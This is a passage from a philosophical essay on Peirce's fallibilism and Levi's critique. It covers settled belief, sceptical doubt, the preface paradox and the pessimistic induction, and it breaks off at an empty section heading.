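Levi thought that Peirce's view of the aim of inquiry left inquirers with no reason to reopen a settled belief. Peirce described the truth as the opinion that investigators would finally reach, and Levi took him to mean that inquirers should aim at that opinion. Levi called this view "messianic realism".

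Suppose the genealogist's aim is a complete and entirely true family tree. She is certain that the Cork entry is true, so she is certain that the finished tree will include it. If she deletes the entry, she may never restore it, or she may replace it with "Dublin". Either would leave her further from her goal, and as she sees it, deleting a true entry cannot bring her closer. She should therefore only add entries, which means she would never correct a mistake. So someone who aims at the final truth cannot accept corrigibility.

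Under Levi's alternative, which he called "secular realism", inquirers need to avoid error only at the next step. Deleting an entry adds no statement to the tree, so it cannot introduce a false one. She may write something false there in five years, but that is not a reason against deleting the entry now. But Levi allowed her to look far ahead when seeking information. If the Cork entry prevents her from connecting two branches of the family, she can delete it in the hope of eventually having a fuller tree.

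The asymmetry looks contrived. A genealogist who cares about accuracy presumably cares whether the tree will be accurate when her grandchildren inherit it. Given what she now believes, reopening the question risks leaving them a false entry, yet under secular realism she should not mind that risk. Levi accepted the asymmetry mainly because the alternative makes every belief permanent. He conceded that his view undermines the idea that science progresses towards the truth, although he thought science could still progress by becoming more informative.

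The philosopher Cheryl Misak, in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, argues that Levi's criticisms do not apply to Peirce, and that the two agree about certainty, revising beliefs and what inquiry is for. Peirce's advice of 1905 supports her, since he told the inquirer to seek beliefs that doubt cannot assail and to stop talking about the "Truth". Finding the register makes the genealogist doubt her belief, so she does not have to choose to give up something she is certain of. Boyd adds that nobody can tell when inquiry has reached the truth, so an inquirer cannot use the final truth to decide what to do next.

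Levi's argument does apply to someone who deliberately reopens a belief she still holds, like the physician who seriously considers a rival theory. Peirce's model of surprise, doubt and inquiry does not describe such a person. Levi wanted a theory that did, which is why the aims of inquiry mattered so much to him.

### Does science contain beliefs?

The conflict between categorical fallibilism and the knowledge standard is a separate problem. Commentators have tried to show that Peirce can hold both principles, most of them by assigning the two to different areas.

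| Reading | Where the knowledge standard applies | Where categorical fallibilism applies |
|---|---|---|
| Science and practice | Practical life | Science |
| Two levels of certainty | Beliefs about the world | Claims to know that those beliefs are true |
| Two points of view | The view of the person inquiring | The view of a philosopher looking on |
| Descriptive reading | Everywhere | Everywhere, though it changes nobody's habits |

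Levi thought that Peirce had different standards for science and practical life, and a passage in *Principles of Philosophy* seems to confirm this (CP 1.55). Peirce wrote that a person who is going to act on a proposition must believe it "without reservation", since doubt can only paralyse action. A scientist, by contrast, must always be ready to "dump his whole cart-load of beliefs" when experience goes against them.

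Peirce went further in the first of his 1898 lectures. His hosts had asked for ideas on "vitally important topics", but he replied that philosophy had little to offer on them, and that belief in the proper sense "has no place in science at all". He explained that full belief is willingness to act on a proposition in a vital crisis, and that pure science has nothing to do with action. Scientists just add the propositions they accept to a list of premises. They call some of these established truths, meaning only that no competent person disputes them today. If someone refutes one tomorrow, the scientist "will be glad to have got rid of an error" (CP 1.635).

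This is hard to reconcile with *The Fixation of Belief*, in which science is a method for settling belief. In *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, Hookway also asks why believing a result would do a scientist any harm. One possibility is that belief gives him a stake in the result. A microbiologist who invests his life savings in a business based on his own discovery might be slow to test it again. But science is cooperative, as Hookway says, and his colleagues have not invested. Another possibility is that full belief always has causes besides the believer's reasons, such as instinct and sentiment, so he cannot completely control it. Hookway considers Peirce's response to this danger excessive, and doubts that anyone has enough self-control to keep all such influences out of his scientific opinions.

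Elizabeth Cooke's objections, which Boyd reports, concern fallibilism itself. If science contains only hypotheses, adding that they might be false is trivial, because that is what makes them hypotheses. The split would also make Peirce a sceptic about science and a dogmatist about everything else, since it requires a scientist to entertain in the laboratory exactly the doubts that he ridiculed in Descartes, and to drop them when she goes home.

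Migotti defends the 1898 claim by arguing that beliefs vary both in strength and in the kind of commitment involved. Chemists hold very strongly, but provisionally, that the atomic number of gold is 79. A man who ventures onto a frozen pond may believe only weakly that the ice will bear him, yet he has staked his safety on it. On Migotti's reading, Peirce excluded only strong beliefs on which people have staked a great deal. If two colleagues of a man suspected of embezzlement stake their careers on the answer, one convinced of his innocence and the other of his guilt, neither is fit to investigate, because neither thinks there is anything to find out.

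The example is persuasive, but the colleagues are unfit because they refuse to learn, and practical belief does not usually involve such a refusal. The woman who believed that her last bus left at 11.40 relied on that belief to get home, and gave it up within a minute of reading the notice. Peirce was also using "belief" in an unusually strong sense. In 1898 he defined it as adopting a proposition as "a possession for all time", whereas in 1905 he described it as a habit that lasts until some surprise begins to dissolve it. Scientists, like everyone else most of the time, can do without beliefs in the 1898 sense, but they hold many in the 1905 sense.

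Migotti comes close to conceding this. He imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a chemist unless she tells him the atomic number of gold. She says "79", and Migotti remarks that it would be odd if the state of mind that saves her life differed from the one she has in the laboratory. If it is the same state, she takes the number for granted in both places. The knowledge standard then applies to science as well, and she need not treat every logical possibility as serious in the laboratory.

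### Two kinds of certainty, or two points of view

Cheryl Misak's solution, as Boyd explains it, distinguishes indubitability from infallibility and does not depend on separating science from practice. Indubitability belongs to beliefs we do not doubt, while infallibility would be absolute certainty that those beliefs are true. On her reading of Peirce, a hypothesis is true if people would believe it after pursuing inquiry as far as it could fruitfully go. Nobody can tell when inquiry has gone that far. As Misak puts it, "the final opinion does not glow in the dark". We can therefore have true beliefs that we do not doubt without ever being absolutely certain that they are true.

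Boyd objects that this only moves the double standard. The bare possibility of error does not count against the belief itself, so it is unclear why it should count when the believer reflects on what she knows. On this view, she could know where she was born without being able to know that she knows it.

The two kinds of certainty are also hard to keep apart. The genealogist's belief that her great-grandfather came from Cork is false only if he came from somewhere else, so if she rules that out, she also rules out that her belief is false. Misak can keep the two apart only by setting a stricter standard for reflection, and Boyd asks why anyone should accept one.

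Cooke distinguishes two points of view instead. An inquirer at work treats her beliefs as settled. When she steps back and considers inquiry as a philosopher would, she sees that any inquirer's beliefs, including her own, might be false. Peirce moved between these viewpoints without warning, which makes him seem to contradict himself. This explains well why both of his remarks sound right.

Cooke also thinks that a good inquirer knows when to take each view by following the rule against blocking inquiry. Boyd thinks this advice is impossible to follow, because people cannot decide to doubt, and because they cannot know which view would advance inquiry if they cannot be sure when it is advancing. Without the advice, Cooke's account explains why the genealogist says different things at different times, but not whether she should reopen the question of Cork.

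Boyd proposes that Peirce was mostly describing inquiry, not laying down rules for it. Peirce defined science narrowly as the search for truth for its own sake, and did not count chemists who worked only on dyes as scientists (CP 1.45). Science in this sense does not guide action, and beliefs are habits of action, so science contains no beliefs by definition. In practical life people do have beliefs, and the mere thought that one of them might be false does not change their habits.

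Boyd therefore separates an epistemic and a practical sense in which someone "should" take every logical possibility of error seriously. Peirce, who was always a fallibilist, agreed that she should in the epistemic sense. He disagreed in the practical sense, because taking every such possibility seriously would make no difference to what she did. Boyd concludes that Peirce could consistently hold all three of Levi's claims.

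But the three-step argument still works when "should" has its epistemic sense. If the genealogist ought, as a matter of good reasoning, to treat Dublin as a serious possibility, then by Levi's standard she does not know that her great-grandfather came from Cork. Boyd avoids this conclusion by reading the knowledge standard as a description of how people's beliefs determine which evidence surprises them. "Serious" then means "worth considering" in one claim and "able to disturb someone" in another. This reading makes Peirce consistent, but he no longer holds the three claims Levi attributed to him.

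Boyd also says that a person who entertains paper doubts is just wasting her time and breaks no epistemic rule. That gives little support to anyone who wants to forbid people to reopen settled beliefs without a reason.

### Common sense that changes

In 1905 Peirce called his position critical common-sensism. Someone who holds it has beliefs he cannot now doubt but expects that people may later doubt some of them. The position therefore combines corrigibility with the knowledge standard, which brings it close to Levi's solution. Boyd cites Peirce's example of the biblical account of human origins, which people could not doubt until the theory of evolution made doubt possible.

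Peirce developed the position in contrast to the common-sense philosophy of Thomas Reid, which he had despised as a young man. Chevalier (2011), in *Thomas Reid in America*, quotes him at twenty-five comparing its effect on the great philosophical systems to that of a "potato-pop-gun" fired at Gibraltar. By 1905 he agreed with Reid about where inquiry has to start, but not about what those starting points are like.

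Reid called these starting points first principles. Jackson (2014), in *Common Sense and Pragmatism*, lists several, including that the things we distinctly remember really happened and that the natural faculties by which we tell truth from error do not deceive us. Reid held that people believe such principles as soon as they understand them, that no argument supports them, and that all reasoning rests on them.

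*Peirce on Intuition, Instinct, & Common Sense* (Boyd and Heney 2017) reports that Peirce complained that Reid's school expected to find a single list of beliefs that would hold for everyone "from Adam down" (CP 5.444), whereas he thought the list changes. He also thought the beliefs on it are vague. People are certain that everyone is mortal, for example, without having settled exactly what "mortal" means. Vagueness helps protect such a belief because it commits them to so little. If someone makes it more precise, say by claiming that a person dies when the heart stops, doctors can make the precise version doubtful by reviving a patient, while the vague one survives.

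The third disagreement was about criticism. Reid thought that a first principle is justified because it comes from a sound natural faculty, whether or not anyone has examined it. Peirce thought that a common-sense belief has to withstand scrutiny before inquirers can rely on it with confidence. He accepted that people often hold beliefs they have never criticised, but said that a lack of criticism does not count in a belief's favour (CP 5.523). Chevalier connects this disagreement with what each man feared. Reid was answering David Hume's scepticism and worried that people might believe too little. Peirce thought it worse for science when researchers believe what they ought to doubt (CP 5.498).

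Jackson argues that surviving such scrutiny gives a belief rational support. Someone who has tried hard to doubt a principle and failed has learned something that a person who never tried has not. The support is limited, since a later attempt may succeed, as it did with the biblical account of human origins. But it gives critical common-sensists a reason for their beliefs beyond the fact that people happen to be sure of them.

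If the genealogist has to regard whatever she does not doubt as absolutely true, it is unclear how she can understand the suggestion that one of these beliefs may be false. Peirce answered that she can distinguish absolute truth from what she does not doubt, though only "in the abstract, and in a Pickwickian sense", that is, not quite literally (CP 5.421). She can do so because she reasons with her own later self and belongs to a circle of people that is itself a kind of loosely connected person. Today she can find nothing to doubt about Cork, but she can understand that her cousin might doubt it, or that she might herself next year after reading the parish register.

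## Does the distinction answer the sceptic?

The genealogist can admit that some of the beliefs she does not doubt may be false, and still rely on all of them. A sceptic, someone who thinks we lack good grounds for our beliefs about the world, will ask what entitles her to do that. She cannot just reply that she feels no doubt. A gambler may feel no doubt that his horse will win when his only reason is a lucky number, and a surgeon may worry about an operation that she has every reason to think went well. If Peirce's whole answer is that nobody feels sceptical doubts, he has changed the subject from whether our beliefs have good grounds to how we feel about them.

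But Peirce also asked for a positive reason for doubt, and whether a reason is good doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Descartes thought he had good reasons, so the distinction works against him only if he was wrong about that.

### Are Descartes' reasons positive reasons?

Like Peirce, Descartes thought that doubt needs a reason. Agler describes an unpublished dialogue in which Descartes' spokesman, Eudoxus, compares philosophers to a painter who has made so many mistakes in a portrait that he should start again on a new canvas. His companions object that they would need powerful reasons to do this with their beliefs. Eudoxus then gives as reasons the unreliability of the senses, dreams and the evil demon. In the *Meditations*, Descartes likewise insists that his doubt comes from careful reasoning and is not a "reckless or frivolous opinion".

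Some of Descartes's reasons for doubt are better than others. His senses have misled him about very small and distant things, which is a positive reason to distrust them about such things. But he admits that these errors give him no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe.

He turns to dreams to reach that belief. He has often been convinced in his sleep that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he can find no certain sign that separates sleep from waking. Peirce conceded much of this in his 1868 paper *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man*, where he wrote that the content of a dream, taken by itself, is "exactly like an actual experience". He added that even after waking we find that the dream differed only in being dark and fragmentary, and that some dreams are so vivid that people later remember them as real events.

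Dreams do cause mistakes, and sometimes they give a positive reason for doubt. A man who vaguely remembers promising his brother a loan, but cannot tell whether he dreamed it, has such a reason, and he can telephone his brother to check. Descartes by his fire has noticed nothing that suggests he is asleep now, and his reason for doubt applies equally to every waking moment of his life.

Dreaming also gives Descartes no reason to doubt arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. To doubt it, he supposes that an all-powerful God may have created him so that he goes wrong every time he adds. If someone thinks fate or chance produced him instead, Descartes replies that the less powerful his maker, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always wrong.

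In the Third Meditation, Descartes says he has no reason to think that a deceiving God exists, so the ground for a doubt that rests on this idea alone is "very tenuous and, if I may say so, metaphysical". He used the demon only to hold back his old opinions, which he admitted were "still very probable", and not as evidence. He thought this was safe because he was concerned only with knowledge, not action.

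By Peirce's standard, the mere possibility of a deceiver is not a positive reason for doubt. In a manuscript that Agler quotes, Peirce says that a true doubt needs "a reason or what is mistaken for a reason" for each of two opinions. He does not doubt whether the inhabitants of Saturn have red hair, because he sees no indication at all either way. Descartes has plenty of indications that he is sitting by a fire but, by his own account, none that anyone is deceiving him.

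Descartes's argument about his origins is better, because it concerns the faculties he uses to form all his beliefs. Peirce himself expected people to doubt a belief once they learned that something other than the facts had produced it. But Descartes has only pointed out that he cannot yet rule this out for his own beliefs.

Descartes could accept all of this and carry on. He was looking for certainty, so even a very slight ground for doubt was enough to set a belief aside temporarily. He and Peirce agree that the ground is slight but disagree about whether it gives anyone reason to start again. Descartes never claimed that his old beliefs were unreasonable, and a sceptic who does claim this is harder to answer.

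### Does Peirce beg the question?

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that Peirce had no answer to the sceptic. In *The Origins of Pragmatism* (1968), he charged Peirce with tacitly assuming that the world "cannot withhold its secrets from a scientific approach". The method of science supposes that there are real things which affect our senses in regular ways. If the sceptic questions whether such things exist, Peirce has assumed the answer.

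Alcoff, in *Charles Peirce's Alternative to the Skeptical Dilemma*, quotes this charge and replies that Peirce never claimed to refute the sceptic on the sceptic's own terms. Peirce had raised the difficulty himself in 1877. He wrote that if the hypothesis of real things is the only support for his method, he cannot use the method to support the hypothesis. He answered that even if investigation cannot prove that there are real things, it "does not lead to a contrary conclusion". He added that everyone uses the method about many things, that it has settled opinion with wonderful success, and that anyone troubled by conflicting propositions already concedes that there is something for those propositions to match. He gave these as his reasons for not doubting the method. He believed that nobody he could influence doubted it either, so he thought that saying more would be "the merest babble".

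This would be weak as a proof. A competent demon would make sure that investigation never led to a contrary conclusion, and would let science go from one success to the next. The point about realities does not exclude the demon either, because he would be a real thing too. But Peirce's remarks explain why people who use the scientific method have no reason to abandon it. People who rely on tenacity or authority sooner or later meet others who believe something else, so using those methods leads people to doubt them. Peirce thought that practising science did not lead people to doubt its method.

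In *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* (1869), Peirce rejected the common claim that absolute scepticism contradicts itself. The absolute sceptic considers every argument, including any argument against him, but never decides whether it is valid. Peirce thought that no such person exists, because thinking consists of drawing inferences, but he did not think that anyone could argue such a person out of his position.

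Peirce expected readers to object that his argument for the laws of logic would have to assume them. He replied that he was not addressing absolute sceptics or people in "fictitious doubt". He added that a reader can feel the force of a particular argument before he knows the general law behind it, just as a man can play billiards well without understanding mechanics.

Whether an argument begs the question depends partly on its audience. People who already investigate things do not dispute that there is something to investigate, and they can accept Peirce's reasons for preferring science to other methods. A sceptic who disputes this can fairly object that the argument begs the question, and Alcoff grants that Ayer is right within narrow limits.

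Alcoff tries to give the Peircean a further argument. A driver at an unfamiliar junction can look at the map, ask a passer-by or go back to the last landmark. No such check would resolve a sceptical doubt, because the sceptic would doubt whatever evidence we found. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell had objected that people can genuinely feel such doubts. Alcoff accepts this, so she distinguishes doubts we could in principle resolve from those we could not. We may never find out whether there is life in the next galaxy, but we can describe what would settle the matter, which we cannot do for the suggestion that the earth came into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it is now.

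This is an improvement because it does not depend on what anyone feels. It gives us a good reason not to spend time on the sceptic's question. But the fact that nobody can settle a question does not show that our usual answer to it has good grounds.

Alcoff also argues that nobody can act consistently with scepticism. Someone who sits down on a chair presupposes that it will hold her weight, and so believes something beyond her own experiences. Yet Alcoff explains why sceptical doubt is harmless by saying that all our actions are consistent with the sceptic's alternatives, such as that scientists are keeping my brain in a vat and feeding it artificial experiences. If sitting down is consistent with my being a brain in a vat, it cannot commit me to denying that I am one. I need only expect the experience of sitting to follow the experience of seeing a chair, and a brain in a vat could expect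 the same.

### The price of a stronger answer

Peirce sometimes wanted more than a reason to ignore the sceptic. He thought science would bring inquirers closer to the truth, and to justify that belief he needed some assurance that human minds can find the truth.

Floridi (1997), in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, distinguishes seven kinds of scepticism in Peirce's writings. Peirce approved of only one, a constructive kind that challenges established beliefs sincerely and gives way when the truth becomes clear. Floridi finds four arguments for rejecting the others, but three of them are insufficient on their own. One is that we all encounter a reality that resists us, but the sceptic can agree and still ask whether we know what it is like. Another is that objects act directly on the mind in perception, which explains why Peirce was not a sceptic but does not show that he was right. The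 third appeals to agreement among inquirers, who might agree indefinitely and still miss the truth.

Peirce's reply to the sceptic therefore depends on his claim that the mind has a natural tendency to guess correctly. He wrote that without a "natural bent" that matches nature's, man "has no chance of understanding nature at all" (CP 6.477). The tendency can be weak, as long as our guesses are not "overwhelmingly more often wrong than right" (CP 5.173). Peirce thought that if even chickens are born with some tendency towards the truth, there is no reason to deny it to human beings.

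Peirce answers Descartes' argument about origins by reversing it. Descartes feared that if chance or nature made him, his faculties were probably unreliable. Peirce thought that a natural origin was a reason to trust them, since an animal that always guessed wrong would not survive, and since the mind is part of the nature it studies. Floridi thinks that Peirce's victory over scepticism depends on this metaphysical view, which he says other fallibilists now seem unwilling to accept. He does not accept it either, and thinks that fallibilists should instead accept that science constructs its picture of the world.

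Peirce himself suggested in 1877 that natural selection might make animals logical about practical matters, but that on other subjects they probably do better with minds full of "pleasing and encouraging visions, independently of their truth". If so, evolution gives us more reason to trust our beliefs about fire than our theories about stars. Evolution is also a scientific finding, so a sceptic who doubts science has no reason to accept an argument that relies on it.

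The rule about settled beliefs does not depend on the natural bent. The carpenter has no positive reason to reopen her belief about the tape measure, so she can leave it closed without any theory of how minds fit the world. She needs such a theory only if she also claims that people who follow the rule will get closer to the truth.

### What universal doubt destroys

Agler finds a different reply in Peirce and Polanyi, who argue that the doubter's method, if applied consistently, would leave him without the means to rebuild his beliefs.

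Peirce complained that Descartes never thought to distinguish ideas that seem clear from ideas that really are. The Jesuit Pierre Bourdin had similarly objected, in Descartes' lifetime, that many people have dreamed that something was clear and certain and later found it doubtful or false. So someone who doubts whether he is awake should also doubt whether his clear ideas are clear, which means Descartes cannot use clearness to tell which beliefs to take back.

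Polanyi extended the point to everything a doubter uses without noticing. Questioning a belief requires language, memory and concentration, and even suspending judgement relies on other beliefs. A doubter who calls a claim unproven assumes either that someone may yet prove it or that nobody can, and either way he already has a view of what a proof would require. Polanyi thought that anyone who tried to give up all of this would fall into a "state of stupor".

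The argument is effective against Descartes, who wanted to doubt everything first and then rebuild his beliefs. Agler takes this argument to be Peirce's main point, and this reading explains how Peirce could say that we cannot *begin* with complete doubt while allowing that absolute scepticism is consistent.

Peirce's distinction is much less effective against a sceptic who is not trying to build a system of knowledge. He can try to show that our beliefs fail by the standards we ourselves apply to evidence, without having to trust those standards himself. In the same way, an auditor can show that a company's accounts break the company's own rules without thinking the rules are any good.

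### If everything would seem the same

The best sceptical argument does this. It does not demand certainty, and it does not depend on anyone's feeling a doubt. Alcoff gives its general form, which we can apply to Descartes' demon as follows:

1. If a demon were deceiving me about the world around me, my experiences would be exactly as they are now.
2. So my experiences are no better evidence for the ordinary world than for the demon.
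3. When the evidence for and against something is equal, I should suspend judgement about it.
4. So I should suspend judgement about the ordinary world.

Replying that nothing suggests there is a demon doesn't answer the sceptic, who says that nothing suggests there isn't one either. *In Defense of a Critical Commonsensist Conception of Knowledge* (2016) attributes the same pragmatist strategy to Peirce and Wittgenstein, that of denying that such scenarios are relevant. To deny their relevance, a Peircean has to find something wrong with the sceptic's argument.

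One possible reply is to question whether our evidence consists of private experiences. Peirce held in 1868 that we have no power of introspection, and that we work out what is going on in our minds from what we know about external things. If he was right, someone who suspends judgement about the external world cannot remain sure of his experiences and then ask whether the world or a demon causes them. But the sceptic can restate his argument without mentioning experiences, since a powerful enough demon could have arranged whatever leads me to believe in tables.

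A Peircean might also use Peirce's pragmatic maxim, which says that our conception of a thing consists entirely of our conception of its possible practical effects. If nobody could ever find a difference between the demon's table and a real one, then "real table" and "perfect imitation of a table" express the same conception. This argument works only if nobody could ever detect the deception, because a demon who might reveal himself tomorrow would make a practical difference. Alcoff also notes that Peirce never dismissed the sceptical problem as meaningless.

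The best place to resist is the step from equal support to suspended judgement. Let W be the ordinary world, D the demon's world and e all my experience. Probability theory then gives:

P(W | e) / P(D | e) = [P(e | W) / P(e | D)] × [P(W) / P(D)]

If my experience is equally likely in either world, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who began by thinking the ordinary world a thousand times more likely than the demon's should still think so. The sceptic can make my experience more likely on his hypothesis by imagining a demon who wants me to have exactly these experiences, but such a specific demon was less likely to begin with. When the evidence does not distinguish between the two worlds, they are equally credible only if they were equally credible at the start. Descartes, who called his ordinary opinions very probable, did not think they were. On Levi's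 theory, a person who fully believes in the ordinary world gives the demon's world a probability of 0, which no experience could raise.

The sceptic will ask where the thousand-to-one odds came from. They cannot have come from experience, which would have been the same whether or not the sceptical hypothesis was true. The Peircean has to answer that she began with them, as everyone does, and that she owes no justification for them until something counts against them. This is the exemption claim, which Peirce supported by arguing that justification has to stop somewhere. His argument shows that she needs some starting point, but not that hers is a good one. If the sceptic insists on starting at even odds, he has to justify those too. A careful sceptic will therefore refuse to name any odds and only point out that the Peircean cannot defend hers.

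Peirce knew how easily anyone can invent such a possibility. In a passage that Agler quotes, he tells his audience that about one person in twenty can be hypnotised into taking ridiculous nonsense for unquestionable truth. He then asks how anyone present knows that he is not a hypnotist, and that "twice two is four" is not a distorted idea he has given them. He wanted to show that even arithmetic is not absolutely certain, but presumably did not expect anyone to stop trusting it.

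Suppose one listener then notices that he cannot account for the last half hour and finds a ticket for a hypnotist's show in his pocket. The possibility is the same as before, but he now has a positive reason to take it seriously, and he can go outside and ask someone what two and two make. The others have no such reason, so Peirce would advise them to go on trusting their arithmetic.

If Peirce really had hypnotised a listener who noticed nothing odd, that listener would follow the same advice just as carefully and go on believing nonsense. He would have done nothing wrong, since he had no evidence of the hypnosis. But the advice gives the other listeners no way to tell that they are not in his position.

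## Is knowing that we often err a reason to doubt a particular belief?

Most of Peirce's listeners had no sign that anyone had hypnotised them, whereas the man with the ticket in his pocket did. Many worries about our beliefs fall between these two cases. The genealogist may know that amateur family trees usually contain mistakes. This is evidence of error, not just the thought that she might be wrong, but it counts against the entry for Cork no more than against any other entry in her tree.

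Peirce's Mr. Make Believe raises a worry of this kind when he says he cannot persuade himself that all his undoubted beliefs are right. Peirce dismisses this as "one of your make-believe facts" and replies that doubt has a threshold. The reply makes sense if the worry is a weak stimulus spread over scores of beliefs, so that too little reaches any one of them to disturb it. Peirce adds that the objector is puzzling himself with a "metaphysical" truth he knows nothing about, since all he has to deal with are his doubts and beliefs and the course of life that changes them. But Mr. Make Believe doesn't need metaphysics to worry, since he may simply remember how often life has changed his mind about things he was sure of.

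### An error somewhere

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described an author who believes every statement in her new book. She remembers that readers and reviewers found errors in her earlier books, among statements she had believed just as firmly, so she writes in the preface that this book must contain errors too. Each of her beliefs seems rational, including the one in the preface, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson distinguished this puzzle from an older one about people who say they believe there is a train at 10.15 but could be wrong. The older puzzle depends on words like "could", whereas the author is reporting what she has learnt from experience.

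He suggested that each of the author's beliefs can be rational even though the whole set is not, and drew the unwelcome conclusion that she must change some of them, without saying which. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) was more lenient. He accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

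Some arithmetic helps explain why it is hard to say which belief should go. Suppose the genealogist's tree has 100 entries, each 99 per cent likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the tree probably contains an error. Suppose a professional then examines the tree and correctly reports that it contains at least one error, without saying where. The chance that the Cork entry is wrong rises from 1 per cent to 0.01/0.634, or about 1.6 per cent. If the professional instead reports exactly one error, the chance stays at 1 per cent, because the error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 entries.

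Peirce was right that Mr. Make Believe has almost no reason to reopen any particular belief. But the genealogist does have good reason to doubt that the whole tree is correct, and this doubt can affect what she does. Suppose she will inherit an estate only if all twenty links in a line of descent are sound. If each link is 99 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that all twenty are is about 82 per cent. A sensible lawyer would have her check all twenty certificates, though she would not have bothered to check any one of them on its own. Following Peirce's advice to reason with a cable instead of a chain would avoid such situations, but people cannot always do so.

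These figures apply only if she is slightly unsure of each entry. If she fully believes all 100 in Levi's sense, each has probability 1, and so does the claim that they are all correct. She then cannot consistently say that she has probably made a mistake, only that she will probably change her mind about something. This is how Levi combined certainty with openness to correction.

If she nevertheless accepted the professional's report of exactly one error, her corpus would be inconsistent. Assuming she valued the entries equally and would not give up the report, she could restore consistency in 100 equally good ways, by giving up any one of the entries. Under Levi's rule for ties, she would keep only what all 100 ways have in common, so she would suspend judgment about every entry. If she then thought each entry equally likely to be the wrong one, she would be 99 per cent sure of Cork, as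 she would have been all along if she had never been certain.

Roush interprets the admission of fallibility differently in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*. For her, an author who admits that she makes mistakes is estimating her own reliability, meaning how likely a statement is to be true given that she believes it. The laws of probability alone do not connect this estimate with the author's confidence in any particular statement, so Roush adds a rule that people should match their confidence to their reliability. If it has rained on 60 per cent of the days when you were 30 per cent confident of rain, then the next time you are 30 per cent confident, you should raise your confidence to 60 per cent. Likewise, an author who has been right about 99 in 100 of the things she was certain of should be 99 per cent sure of the next one.

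Levi could answer that the genealogist takes the Cork entry to be true, so for her it is one of the 99. But she would have said the same about the entry that turned out to be wrong. Someone who knows her own track record has a reason to be slightly less than certain, even if that reason is too weak to make her reopen any belief.

### Theories that scientists gave up

According to Olsson, Peirce opposed absolute certainty about matters of fact because many theories in the history of science were once taken for the absolute truth and later found to be false. Philosophers now call this argument the pessimistic induction. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave an extreme version, claiming that all past beliefs about nature had sooner or later turned out false, so the probability that a current one will do better "must be close to zero". Shanahan (2026) examines the argument in *The Pessimistic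 Induction* and defends a more optimistic view of an important class of current scientific claims.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan published the best-known list of once-successful theories that were later rejected. It includes the theories of the crystalline spheres thought to carry the planets, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were thought to give off) and caloric (a supposed fluid of heat).

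The American philosopher Kyle Stanford traces the failures of past theories to how scientists choose them. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. They have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that would later replace it, even though the evidence they already had supported that theory too. We may be in the same position. In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford takes a view of science much like the one Makinson's author takes of his own book, expecting many central claims of current science to be overturned but thinking that we generally cannot predict which ones.

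Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, replies that unconceived alternatives (theories nobody has thought of) show only that we might be mistaken: "Fallibility is not failure." This is a good answer to someone who argues only that such theories may exist. But Stanford also argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked such theories, and how often this has happened is evidence of how likely it is to happen again.

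Stanford thinks that expecting upheaval in science should affect how research money is spent. Someone who expects current theories to last has a reason to give lower ratings to proposals that contradict them, while someone who expects many of them to fall does not. A grant committee that funds more radical proposals because it expects many current theories to fall has a real doubt by Peirce's behavioural standard, even though the doubt is not about any single theory.

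Stanford also reverses Peirce's rule that doubt requires a specific reason. He recommends treating a successful theory as a useful tool until there is specific evidence that it describes the world accurately. His example of a claim that has earned belief is that fossils are the remains of living things, which he thinks is supported by more than the elimination of its rivals.

The more sensible default depends partly on how often successful theories have failed. Laudan's list cannot settle this because he chose theories that had failed. Norton reports that Moti Mizrahi instead drew random samples of 40 items labelled "theory" and 40 labelled "law". Scientists had abandoned six of the theories (15 per cent) and five of the laws (12.5 per cent). The samples are small, and the figures may be too low because recent theories have had less time to fail, but they are far below Kuhn's near-certainty.

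Norton's main objection is that the pessimistic induction ignores the evidence for current theories. No astronomer should stop believing that the planets orbit the sun because the ancient astronomer Ptolemy thought they orbited the earth. At most, Norton says, past failures are a reason to assess our current evidence cautiously. This is convincing when that evidence is much better than Ptolemy's. But the failed theories had evidence too, so a current theory's evidence sets it apart from them only if it is stronger than the evidence they usually had, or of a different kind.

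Roush argues that present science is different from past science, because scientists now use methods their predecessors lacked, such as randomly assigned control groups. She thinks that any relevant difference in method is enough to block the induction from past errors, and that the pessimist then has to show that we are still just as unreliable. This demands too little of the optimist. If ten generations in a row had adopted new methods and still gone wrong, the newness of the eleventh generation's methods would be little reason to trust them.

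Under her other, more useful test, one method is more reliable than another if it catches every error the other catches and some that the other misses. She also points out that scientists in the early twentieth century developed ways of ruling out whole classes of theories without thinking of each member. Stanford's history of overlooked rivals is much less worrying where scientists can do this, but it remains relevant where they still eliminate rivals one at a time.

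### Levi's reply to the argument from past error

Levi thought the argument undermined itself. In a passage that Olsson quotes, he points out that we call past views false only because we trust our present ones. We say that phlogiston does not exist because we accept the chemistry that replaced it. He asks what "principle of selectivity" lets us rely on this part of our current view while insisting that the rest contains error.

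But we can often tell that there were errors without trusting any current theory. Suppose doctors have explained a disease by four theories in turn, each incompatible with the others. At most one is true, so at least three are false, possibly including the current one. This inference requires only logic and the historical belief that doctors held these theories.

The pessimist can also assume, for the sake of argument, that our current theories are true, and then use that assumption to undermine the case for them. Wray (2018) notes that Laudan's critics have reconstructed his argument as a reductio ad absurdum of this kind. If current theories are true, many earlier theories were false despite their success. Success is therefore a poor sign of truth, so we should not use it to argue that current theories are true. This reasoning is coherent, but it removes only one argument for the theories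 and does not show that any of them is false.

Levi's question still has force against an argument that covers every belief we have. A person who concludes that all her beliefs are probably false must include her beliefs about doctors and their theories, and so loses her evidence for that conclusion. Norton similarly argues that the pessimistic induction is itself an inductive argument, much weaker than those in our best science, so it cannot discredit them without discrediting itself.

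Levi's question can be answered if the argument targets fewer beliefs. Our belief that chemists once taught the phlogiston theory comes from reading what they wrote. The theory's failure is a reason to distrust the way they explained burning, but not the way historians read books. We can therefore rely on the historical belief while doubting theories that scientists reached in the same way as the phlogiston theorists. So Levi's reply limits how many beliefs the argument can call into question at once, but does not show that the argument is incoherent.

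### When other people disagree

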